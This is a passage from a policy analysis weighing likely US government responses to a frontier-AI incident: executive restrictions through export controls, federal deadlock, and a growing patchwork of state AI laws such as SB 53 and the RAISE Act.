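### Executive action alone

The administration would almost certainly act before Congress. It has already shown that it can restrict a model through export controls, and it could do so within days. It could also ask the companies for a stricter accord, or set up the board that Trump mentioned in September.

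An executive order would not require members of Congress to concede anything. Companies would carry most of the risk, since officials could restrict a product under powers that give its owner little chance to respond. Supporters of state law would lose little directly, because an executive order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

If the restrictions seemed to work, pressure for a statute might ease, because Trump and Republican leaders could argue, as they did in 2026, that the government needs no new powers. If officials acted too late, or shut down a model that hospitals relied on and then lost in court, both companies and safety groups would have a stronger case for legislation. A new majority could also hold hearings on the response, which Democrats could not arrange in 2026. Again as a rough forecast, executive action would more likely than not still be the only binding federal response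 a year after the incident.

### Deadlock and further state laws

Federal inaction would leave the states to respond, and they could move quickly. New York's new office could add reporting rules, and California already has a proposal for "speed limits" on AI development. State action is compatible with executive action, so the two would probably happen together. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

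In this case the concessions are only postponed. Companies would face more rules, and those rules would probably differ more from state to state, since legislators responding to the same disaster might require audits in one state and ban risky releases in another. The cost argument for preemption, which is weak while three states have nearly the same law, would become stronger. States would also resist preemption more, because more officials would have laws to defend.

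Data-breach notification has been governed by differing state laws, without a general federal statute, for more than twenty years. Frontier AI may not stay that way as long, because far fewer companies would have to agree on a federal law and a second incident could come sooner. But if the companies asked for a federal ceiling on state rules after several states had adopted stronger ones, they would have to offer much more in return than SB 53's disclosure duties.
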